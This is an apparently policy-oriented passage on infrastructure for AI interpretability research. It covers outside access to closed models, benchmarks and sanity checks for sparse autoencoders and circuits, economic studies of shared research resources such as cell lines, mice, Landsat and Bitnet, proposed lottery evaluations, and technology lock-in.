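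Neither company's programme lets the wider research community read activations from a closed model. This level of access is almost nonexistent for closed models, even though it would support most interpretability research. Years ago, GovAI suggested a modest version, in which researchers would get special logins with deeper access than commercial customers have.

A developer could try this at lower risk with a model it has retired. An old model's trade secrets are worth less, and its theft would do less harm because open-weight models of similar ability are often available by then. Fifty vetted groups could run experiments for a year under a limit on total downloads. If several groups found results that also held in the developer's current model, that would be a strong argument for opening a newer model to outside researchers. If they found nothing they couldn't have learned from an open-weight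 model, the developer could fairly say that lack of access to closed models isn't what limits the field.

*Model access for third-parties* raises a different worry, which is that if companies keep their best models for internal use, their own researchers will have much better AI research assistants than outsiders. Embedded teams narrow this gap only for their own members, and even a very good service for reading activations from older models would not close it.

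### Is there a legal duty to give researchers access?

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these teams voluntarily. Both programmes follow the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not law. Casper and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would have strong incentives to limit access unless the law required them to grant it. They cite Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than direct access to source code.

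Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can require the developer to provide access, including to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined. This power belongs to the Commission, so a university group can't use it to pursue its own question. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but it doesn't spell out what that means.

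A closer precedent from social media is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers apply for data held by very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A national regulator vets the applicants, and the company must then supply the data or propose another way to meet the request. The law covers platforms' data, not a language model's activations, but it stops companies from choosing who studies them, which no embedded programme has done.

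Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Any law would have to specify the kind of access. If it required only "access to the model", a developer could comply by offering text output, which anyone with an account already has.

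## How can the field check a growing number of results?

Explanations of a language model are harder to test than a chip, because nobody specified how the model should work inside. A chip designer can feed a known signal into a finished chip and check whether the right one comes out. An explanation of a model can be readable and plausible but wrong, even when the software that produced it has no bugs. If shared infrastructure lets ten times as many people produce explanations, the field must be able to tell good ones from bad to learn more from them.

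### Random controls

An easy check is to apply a method where there is little or nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Such a transformer hasn't been trained, so it has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. A feature may respond to "whale" just because "whale" is a different word from "table". A readable feature in a trained model could also reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

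Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with controls in which some of the autoencoder's weights had to stay at or near random values. Their main comparisons were close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
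| How well a feature's description predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The control in the first and last rows was mild, though. It required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which leaves a component of up to 0.6 that training can point anywhere (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is enough to learn a lot. When the directions could not move at all, the rebuilt share fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training does find something. But in one comparison, the accuracy of detecting a concept from one feature was 0.70 with or without trained directions, so that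 measure is weak evidence by itself. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck.

The team also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs rebuilt about 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. A safety researcher looking for signs of a rare behaviour would be badly misled by the 71%.

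Researchers can also check a result by repeating the training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. There may be several good ways to divide up the same activations, so the other 70% aren't necessarily false. But a claim about how a model works shouldn't depend on a feature that disappears on retraining.

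### Scoring a circuit

Controls can expose a weak method, but researchers also need to know which of two reasonable methods is better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods. One of its two tracks tests claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that supposedly does a particular task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

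To test a circuit, evaluators run the model on this sentence but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a different sentence, for example one with the names swapped. The rest of the model now pushes towards the wrong name. If the model still strongly prefers "Mary", the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour. The measure is

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated)

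Each term is the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. "Full" is the untouched model, and "ablated" is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the gap is 0.9 in the full model, 0.1 in the ablated model and 0.7 when only the circuit is intact. Then

faithfulness = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

and the circuit recovers 75% of the behaviour. Simply dividing 0.7 by 0.9 would give 78%, because it would credit the circuit with the 0.1 that is there without it.

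A "circuit" containing the whole model would score 100%, so the scoring also has to account for size. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculates the average distance from 100%. Faithfulness above 100% therefore counts as an error too. If a circuit reached a gap of 1.1, for example, its faithfulness would be 125%, because it left out parts of the model that work against the right answer. A second score rewards going above 100%, for researchers who only want to find the parts that help produce the right answer.

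Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits on four open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The most direct method, exact patching, replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, which takes a separate run for each connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects in a few runs. A refined version averages the estimate over several steps between the two inputs. In the first three columns of results, lower is better:

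| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Refined attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The last column comes from a small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Exact patching did worse than guessing here, although it had the best score on GPT-2 Small. The models differ, and the team gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as proof that a circuit is the right one. Mueller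 and colleagues also point out that testing connections separately can miss how they work together. If either of two connections is enough to produce "Mary", removing one at a time has no effect and both look unimportant.

### Finding a carried digit

The other track in MIB tests whether a model represents a particular intermediate step. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1, while someone adding 30 and 47 carries nothing. If certain features of a model hold the carried digit, then copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

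| What the researchers swapped | Carried digit | Position of the right answer, easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this purpose | 54% | 74% |
| Selected neurons | 47% | 69% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38% | 55% |
| All activations at that point | 35% | 47% |

The method in the first row has an advantage because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer because the team selected both in the same way. In that comparison, the features did no better than the neurons they were meant to improve on.

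With Gemma 2 2B, every method scored near chance on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a "carry the one" step. This result is useful because the schoolbook method is the kind of explanation people find convincing.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition run on MIB, in which entrants improved on these baselines. On one track, combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effect was unstable. On the other, methods that could learn non-linear relationships made substantial gains. Those gains are harder to interpret, because a flexible enough method might do some of the addition itself, and its score would then partly measure the method instead of the model.

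### Rating sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so a benchmark for autoencoders has to use indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight such measures. One tests whether changing a few features can make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Another looks for gaps in a feature, such as one that is active on 95% of words starting with S but misses the rest for no apparent reason.

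Before SAEBench, most researchers judged a new autoencoder design by how well it rebuilt activations using few features. SAEBench showed that this was a poor guide. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were somewhat worse at rebuilding activations than the best designs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual settings.

Some of the new measures were also unreliable. Chanin, who had helped write SAEBench, audited six of them in 2026. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. Evaluators delete the features most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves. Chanin applied a version of this test to artificial data with known features and included a perfect autoencoder built from those features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained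 autoencoders. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

Random noise is also a problem, and it gets worse as more people take part. When Chanin ran spurious correlation removal five times on one autoencoder, deleting 500 features each time, the average score was 0.351 and the standard deviation was 0.022. If 20 groups submitted equally good autoencoders, the highest score would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, a lead of 0.04 due only to chance. Chanin's most reliable measure tests concept detection on 113 datasets, up from five in the original version. Its standard deviation was 0.002, so the chance lead would be only 0.004. Even this measure was still poor at distinguishing small variations on one design, which is what most new papers propose.

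### Detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability methods can recognize a concept in a text and make a model talk about it, which is called steering. It took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts with and without each one. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

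| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tests and takes far less compute to produce.

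The detection result is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it first appears. Using labelled examples to choose a feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the features' labels caused much of the original shortfall. Counting words did almost as well as any other method, which suggests that the test was too easy to show whether a method had captured a concept or just its vocabulary.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the labels by matching features to the tags that people put on their questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept the 50 best matches on each site. On several sites, these features steered the model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The researchers also reran the original AxBench setup with 100 randomly chosen features and replicated its poor scores.

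Their own result shows that some features steer well, not that a typical feature does. They also took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of testing LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting did better on those concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the language model judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that was plainly about the concept.

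### A practical test at Google DeepMind

The most influential negative result came in 2025 from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, they should already beat simpler tools at some useful task. They chose detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. To make the task hard, they tested on datasets they had not trained on, with new jailbreaks (prompt tricks for getting round a model's safeguards).

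A linear probe trained directly on the activations did better on the unfamiliar prompts than detectors built from autoencoder features, with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on these prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

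The team also trained a probe on the original autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower because the autoencoder had discarded information useful for detecting harmful prompts. Across 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, this probe would misjudge about 49 pairs instead of one.

This result and similar findings elsewhere led the team to shift away from basic autoencoder research, but Smith and colleagues cautioned that results from one task aren't conclusive. "Harmful intent" may be a vague human category that the model doesn't represent in any simple way, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not help.

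Other teams' results were mixed but mostly agreed. Smith and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found autoencoders slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

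The best argument for autoencoders is that a probe finds only what someone already thought to look for. Smith and colleagues saw some evidence for this. One of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and they realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods. The evidence against using autoencoders as detectors is strong, but their value for discovering the unexpected remains largely untested.

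### When a benchmark becomes the target

A common objection to benchmarks is that researchers start optimising for the score. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a few unreadable features do all the reconstruction of the activations. Its average feature would be very easy to interpret, but the autoencoder would explain almost nothing. Benchmarks also favour questions whose answers a program can score. Checking whether a method finds a carried digit is easy compared with checking an account of why a model deceived someone.

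Hidden test sets help with part of this problem. Entrants to MIB upload their circuits to be scored on private examples. For the task with Mary and John, these examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A method that has only adapted to the public examples will do worse on the private ones. But hiding the data doesn't fix a bad measure. Spurious correlation removal would have ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 worse ones even with hidden data.

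Planted ground truth can expose a bad measure, as it did in Chanin's audit, but the result can depend on what researchers choose to plant. In Chanin's artificial data, activations are sums of separate features, which may be only roughly true of real models. Across reasonable variations of that data, the correlation between spurious correlation removal scores and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who tried only one version could have concluded that the measure was excellent.

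The field has not settled on a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists the lack of widely accepted benchmarks among the main open problems and leaves open whether explanations of a model have an objective ground truth. Several imperfect checks are more likely to catch a false explanation than one leaderboard is, and some checks are cheap. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, or $36 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. A random control costs about the same. A shared service could train a control for every autoencoder that users submit and publish both scores together.

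## What has shared infrastructure done for research?

Economists have measured what happened to research when cell lines, laboratory mice, satellite images and computer networks became cheaper or easier to use. None of these studies is about AI, but they are the best evidence on whether cheaper experiments bring in more researchers and whether those researchers produce more, which are the middle steps of the argument for sharing. The same methods could measure what a service for AI safety researchers has achieved.

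### Why usage counts prove little

The operators of a service can easily count its users, downloads and papers. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, for example, reports large increases in downloads of images from Landsat, a series of US Earth-observing satellites, after the images became free online in 2008. The increases show that people wanted the images, but they don't measure the effect on research, because a scientist who once bought six carefully chosen images might now download 600 and write the same paper.

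Counting papers avoids that problem, but a more serious one remains because services attract people who would have done the work anyway. Suppose the users of a GPU service publish 100 papers. If the teams behind 80 of them would otherwise have rented GPUs or found a partner with a cluster, the service caused only 20. Those teams are also likely to sign up first, because they already have a project. A count can also miss benefits, since a student who learns on the service and later buys a GPU may never mention the service in a paper.

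### Difference-in-differences

Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose some research groups get access to a service and similar groups don't. They publish these numbers of papers a year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the service | 20 | 32 |
| Similar groups without it | 10 | 14 |

Afterwards, the groups with the service publish 18 more papers than the others, but they were already 10 ahead. Their own output rose by 12, but the other groups' output rose by 4 without any help, perhaps because the whole field was growing. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

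(32 − 20) − (14 − 10) = 8

The answer depends on how many papers the first set of groups would have published without the service. The calculation assumes that they would have added 4 papers, as the other groups did, and reached 24. If they had instead grown by 40%, like the other groups, they would have reached 28, and the service would have caused only 4 of their papers. Studies that count citations usually compare percentages.

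Both versions fail if the service picked groups that were about to do much better anyway. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events that changed access for reasons unrelated to the research. They also check whether the two sets of groups had similar trends before access changed.

Difference-in-differences can count research that moves between groups as an increase in research. Suppose the groups with the service and the groups without it each publish 20 papers a year in total, and then work that would produce 5 papers a year moves to the groups with the service. The totals become 25 and 15, and the method gives 5 − (−5) = 10 extra papers, although the field still publishes 40.

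### Cell lines in a public collection

A biological resource centre collects living material, such as microbes and cell lines (cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). It checks what each sample is, keeps it alive and supplies copies to other scientists. Without such a centre, a biologist has to get cells from the laboratory that made them, which may be a rival or may send the wrong ones. Researchers found that a vigorous cell line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of the cell lines widely used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on years of cancer research.

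Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the largest such centre, in the 1980s and 1990s. The collections moved because an institute ran short of money or a scientist changed jobs, not because particular cell lines had become popular. Furman and Stern counted citations, before and after the move, to 108 articles that had each first described a cell line in the collections. They compared these with 108 articles from the same journals, mostly on closely related topics.

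The move raised citations by between 57% and 135%, depending on the statistical model. The effect grew over time, from about 40% shortly after the move to more than 125% ten years later.

In the same data, comparing citations only after the cell lines moved to ATCC would greatly overstate the effect of the move. In a model that separates this effect from other differences between the articles, those whose cell lines went to ATCC drew 112% more citations than the comparison articles for reasons other than the move, and the move itself added a little over 70%. After the move, these articles therefore received about 2.12 × 1.7 = 3.6 times as many citations as the others, and a simple comparison would attribute the full 260% difference to ATCC.

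Much of the new use came from institutions citing an article for the first time, whose number rose by 98%. The gain was largest for articles that had been moderately cited before the move, which is a reason for a shared library to keep more than the most popular items. Furman and Stern give the example of a microbe from a Yellowstone hot spring, which scientists deposited at ATCC when it had no known practical use. More than 15 years later, it became essential to PCR, the standard method for copying DNA.

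The move mainly meant that a central catalogue listed the cell lines, somebody had checked them and the supply was reliable. Price and legal permission don't seem to explain the gains, since the cell lines were already publicly available without patents or special contracts, and ATCC charged an average of $223 for each. Furman and Stern emphasize the checking. The gain was somewhat larger for articles from less prestigious journals, where readers have more reason to doubt the material. Citations from papers that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150%, while those from single-subject papers fell slightly. Furman and Stern argue that complex projects lose more if a cell line turns out to be the wrong one. But scientists from other fields are also less likely to know the original laboratory, so a public catalogue would help them most even if nobody checked the cells.

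The economists also tested whether citations had merely moved from other articles by the same scientists on related material. Those articles gained some citations rather than losing them.

They estimate that shared libraries generate citations at a lower cost than funding new research does. They assume that adding a cell line to a collection costs $10,000, the top of the range in an earlier survey. An article from a leading biology department receives about 24.6 citations in its first five years. A 68% increase would add 16.7 citations at about $600 each, whereas funding new research costs at least $2,887 per citation. This assumes that a typical cell line would gain as much as those in the sample, which came from specialized collections and were associated with unusually well-cited articles. The gain would have to be nearly five times smaller to remove the cost advantage.

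### Mice under patent

In one field of mouse genetics, the main obstacle was getting permission to use patented methods. DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. One produces onco mice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had to secure costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

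Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, followed citations to the articles that first described 2,171 mice. The agreements covered 130 of them. Most of the others were knock-out mice, made by a method whose patent the University of Utah did not enforce, so access to them stayed the same. The working paper gives these changes for the mice that the agreements covered:

| Citations | Change |
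|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| All, in the first three years after a transition period | +22% |
| All, in later years | +43% |
| From senior authors who had not cited that mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |

Research also went in new directions. Papers citing a mouse usually contain fewer new keywords over time, as researchers return to the same topics. After the agreements, the number of new keywords kept falling for knock-out mice but rose for Onco and Cre-lox mice.

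Before the agreements, scientists could get Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards practical applications, while Cre-lox mice were hard to get at all. Afterwards, citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals and citations to Cre-lox mice rose in basic ones. The extra work appeared where each restriction had been tightest, which is better evidence that the restrictions mattered than the overall 30% figure is.

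The agreements cut the price, removed DuPont's claims on later discoveries and made sure that the Jackson Laboratory, a large non-profit supplier, would stock the mice. These changes came at the same time, though, so the study can't separate their effects.

In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against the worry that free access will lead people to stop creating things. It is weaker evidence about companies that develop AI models, because academic scientists can benefit from citations even when they earn nothing from the mouse.

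### Satellite images

From 1985 to 1995, a private operator sold Landsat images for $4,400 each and forbade buyers to share them. The US government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that a typical study needed at least six images, so its cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000. If three teams shared one set, each would pay $5,000, so sharing could save each team almost as much as the price cut did.

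The change applied to the whole world at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But clouds and technical faults had left some places with few clear images by 1985, and cheaper access to the archive would help less there, so the economists used those places for comparison. They divided the Earth into squares about 115 miles across, matched roughly 24,000 publications to nearly 3,000 study locations, and compared squares that had many good images with squares that had few.

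Annual publications about the well-photographed squares tripled relative to the other squares, and highly cited publications increased sixfold. Both increases started from a very low base. The average square had 0.15 publications a year and only 0.0019 highly cited ones, or about one per square every 500 years, so the sixfold increase rests on fairly few papers. A more cautious measure of the effect is the chance that a square had any publication in a given year, which rose by about half.

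Most of the growth came from scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat were 15% more likely than papers by established users to cover a place nobody had studied with Landsat before. They also introduced more new words, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. One group of new words concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China. Local researchers had a reason to study it that most Western users lacked.

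These comparisons between newcomers and established users are weaker evidence than the comparison between squares. Science was growing quickly in China and several other countries in the 1990s, so some of these people might have entered the field even at the old price. The estimate for publications holds up when the economists leave out Chinese squares, but they call their diversity results descriptive rather than causal.

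### Networks and partners

Bitnet, an early computer network, carried e-mail and files between universities in the 1980s. It gave people access to one another rather than to a particular tool. Three institutions were connected in 1981, and 225 were connected by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used the dates on which universities connected and papers from seven electrical engineering journals. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs among 270 US universities, they recorded whether the two had written a paper together in each year.

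Once both universities in a pair had Bitnet, their rate of collaboration rose by about 40%. The starting rate was again low, at about one pair in 750 in an average year. Universities chose when to connect, so some may have joined because their researchers were already planning more joint work. But collaboration did not rise noticeably before both were connected, or when only one was, which suggests that the network itself contributed.

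The benefits went mostly to middle-tier universities. The economists split universities into three equal tiers by past research funding. Collaboration between top- and middle-tier universities rose by 133%, and the effect was several times larger for pairs in the same area, such as MIT and Northeastern, than for distant ones. Middle-tier universities also published more in these journals overall. Output did not rise significantly in the bottom tier, even though those universities had the most to gain from easier contact with distant experts.

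The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so more from one university meant fewer from somewhere else. Agrawal and Goldfarb therefore say they can't tell whether Bitnet made research more productive overall. A later paper, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), used patents, whose number isn't fixed in this way. It found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after Bitnet arrived, mainly because new teams formed.

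Partners also mattered when a tool became cheap. Microsoft sold the Kinect, a motion sensor, as a games accessory, but hackers soon adapted it for other uses, which suddenly made motion sensing much cheaper for researchers. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that this brought in specialists from other fields, who collaborated with generalists, researchers whose knowledge spans several areas. Teams also needed motion-sensing specialists less. Something similar could happen with interpretability, where a psychologist may have a good question about a model but need a partner who knows which activations to read.

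### Who gained, and why

The percentages aren't comparable, because each study measures something different:

| Study | What became easier | Main estimate | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and Stern | getting verified cell lines | 57–135% more citations per article | institutions new to the cell line |
| Murray and colleagues | using patented mice | 30% more citations per article | senior authors new to the mouse |
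| Nagaraj and colleagues | buying and sharing satellite images | three times as many publications per well-photographed place | lower-ranked universities and poorer countries |
| Agrawal and Goldfarb | working with people elsewhere | 40% more collaboration per pair of universities | middle-tier universities near top ones |

Newcomers did well in every case, but they weren't necessarily new to science. The mouse study counts even a famous professor as a new author if they try a different mouse. The evidence is strong that easier access spreads a resource to more people, and fairly strong that it widens the range of topics studied. The evidence that it increases the total number of researchers is much weaker. The Landsat study comes closest to showing this, but people new to satellite images may have left other research to use them.

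No single feature of sharing explains all the gains. Research with cell lines benefited even though the lines became neither cheaper nor legally freer, so checking the lines and supplying them reliably can be enough. Research with mice benefited when legal restrictions were removed, and research with Landsat data benefited when the data became free and users were allowed to share it. Each reform may simply have removed the main obstacle in its field. If so, a free GPU service will most help groups that have a question and the skills but no hardware, and will do little for groups that lack a mentor.

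These results probably overstate what a typical shared resource achieves, because economists tend to study resources that many people used, which leave enough data to analyse. The LISP machines that DARPA bought in the 1980s would be a poor subject for such a study because they went out of use within a few years. Citations and publications also don't measure whether a result is right. Laboratories can verify a cell line's identity, but interpretability researchers are still arguing about how to verify an explanation, so more papers are a less reliable sign of progress in interpretability.

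### Counts from AI safety programmes

Most of the evidence on AI safety infrastructure is still the kind of count that the economists set out to improve on. NDIF, for example, lists 32 papers that used its remote service. Some of the teams could have managed without it, so 32 is only an upper limit on how many of those papers exist because of the service.

Sorting the 32 papers by model size would give a rough idea of how many needed a shared service. A group with one good GPU could have studied Llama 3.1 8B on its own. But a paper on Llama 3.1 405B from a department with two GPUs probably owes its existence, or at least its choice of model, to a shared service.

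The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has offered safety researchers free use of a GPU cluster. A list of papers from such a cluster is even weaker evidence of the cluster's effect if the operator chooses among applicants. Reviewers favour people with a clear plan and a good record, who are also the people most likely to find GPUs elsewhere. Better reviewing therefore makes the list more impressive but less informative about what the cluster contributed.

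Training programmes have the same problem. MATS reports that 80% of its early fellows went into AI safety or security. The programme changed the careers of 15% of them if 65% would have done so anyway, or 60% if 20% would have. Courses that teach many people the same tools are even harder to assess, because a graduate's later papers may reflect the course, the tools or the determination that led them to apply.

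MATS may already have the data for a better estimate. In its summer 2026 round, about 800 applicants scored above the automated cut-off. People just above and just below it must have been very similar, so a large difference in their later careers would be evidence that MATS caused it. But passing the cut-off gave people only a chance of a place. MATS made 126 offers, so about 16% of those who passed got one, and the share was probably lower among people near the cut-off. If a place raised someone's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, passing the cut-off would raise it by at most about 5. Detecting an effect that small would take well over a thousand people on each side, so MATS would have to combine many rounds.

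### A lottery for scarce places

A lottery would give a much clearer answer. Whenever a service has more qualified applicants than places, it could choose among them at random. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, so researchers wouldn't need to adjust statistically for ambition or talent. NDIF's ordinary access is free and open to eligible users, so it doesn't need a lottery. But a lottery could allocate scarce resources such as reserved time on NDIF's largest models, free GPUs on a cluster, and fellowship places.

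It could work like this:

1. Reviewers reject applicants who couldn't use the place well. They may also admit a few outstanding ones directly and leave them out of the study.
2. The remaining applicants record their plans, past work and current hardware.
3. The organizers sort them into groups with similar hardware and draw winners at random within each group.
4. Everyone agrees to a follow-up after one, three and five years, whether they win or lose.
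5. Assessors who don't know who won judge the resulting work. They also rerun the main experiment from a random sample of papers on each side.

Sorting by hardware lets the organizers see who benefits. If winners with no GPUs do far better than losers with none, while winners with large clusters do no better than losers with large clusters, the service should give priority to people without hardware. The main gap in the economic studies is that they count results without checking them, and the reruns address this.

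The number of applicants is the main difficulty. Suppose 30% of the losers complete a study within a year and access raises this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each side needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the gap between them. Here that is 16 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 0.15² ≈ 167, or 334 in all. The European pilot of NDIF's software had 29 applicants. With so few, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points, more than the effect under study. Several services would probably have to run the same lottery and pool their results.

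Some winners will never log in, but the organizers still have to count them as winners. The people who log in are likely to be the keenest, so comparing only them with the losers would bring back the original bias. If 60% of the winners use the service and it raises their completion rate by 15 points, the gap between all winners and all losers is 9 points. Dividing 9 by 0.6 gives the 15-point effect on those who used it. But detecting a 9-point gap takes about 450 people on each side. A little help with getting started would lead more winners to use the service, which would widen the gap and considerably reduce the number of people needed.

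Many applicants who lose the lottery will find GPUs elsewhere. The comparison is still useful, because a funder wants to know what the service adds to the alternatives people already have. But if winners share their results or access with losers, the losers benefit too, and the service looks less useful than it is. Drawing lots among whole laboratories would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

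A short study could miss most of the benefit. The effect of moving cell lines to ATCC roughly tripled over ten years, and the effect of the mouse agreements roughly doubled after the first three years. Guaranteeing a place a year later to those who lose the draw would end the comparison just as the longer-term effects began to appear. Giving them better odds in the next draw would also compensate them, and would preserve more of the comparison.

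A host can also randomize among models instead of people. NDIF's largest machine can hold either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek R1, but not both. If researchers wanted two such models about equally, NDIF could choose one at random each month to keep loaded, and compare how many experiments people start on each. This would measure only whether waiting for a model to load discourages people, but it would need no applicants and cost almost nothing.

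## When does a common standard hold research back?

A tool is more useful to each researcher when many others use it, because they can open one another's files and build on one another's findings. This also gives them a reason to keep using the tool after a better one appears, an effect economists call lock-in.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that lock-in can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, the remaining drivers choose it too, whether or not it is the better side.

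The mathematical version works equally well for file formats. Suppose laboratories choose one at a time between formats A and B, and keep what they choose. For each format,

payoff = the laboratory's own liking for it + r × the number of laboratories already using it

Half the laboratories like A better by 4 units, the other half like B better by 4 units, and r is 0.1. A laboratory that likes A will still choose B if

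0.1 × (users of B − users of A) > 4

that is, if B leads by more than 40 users.

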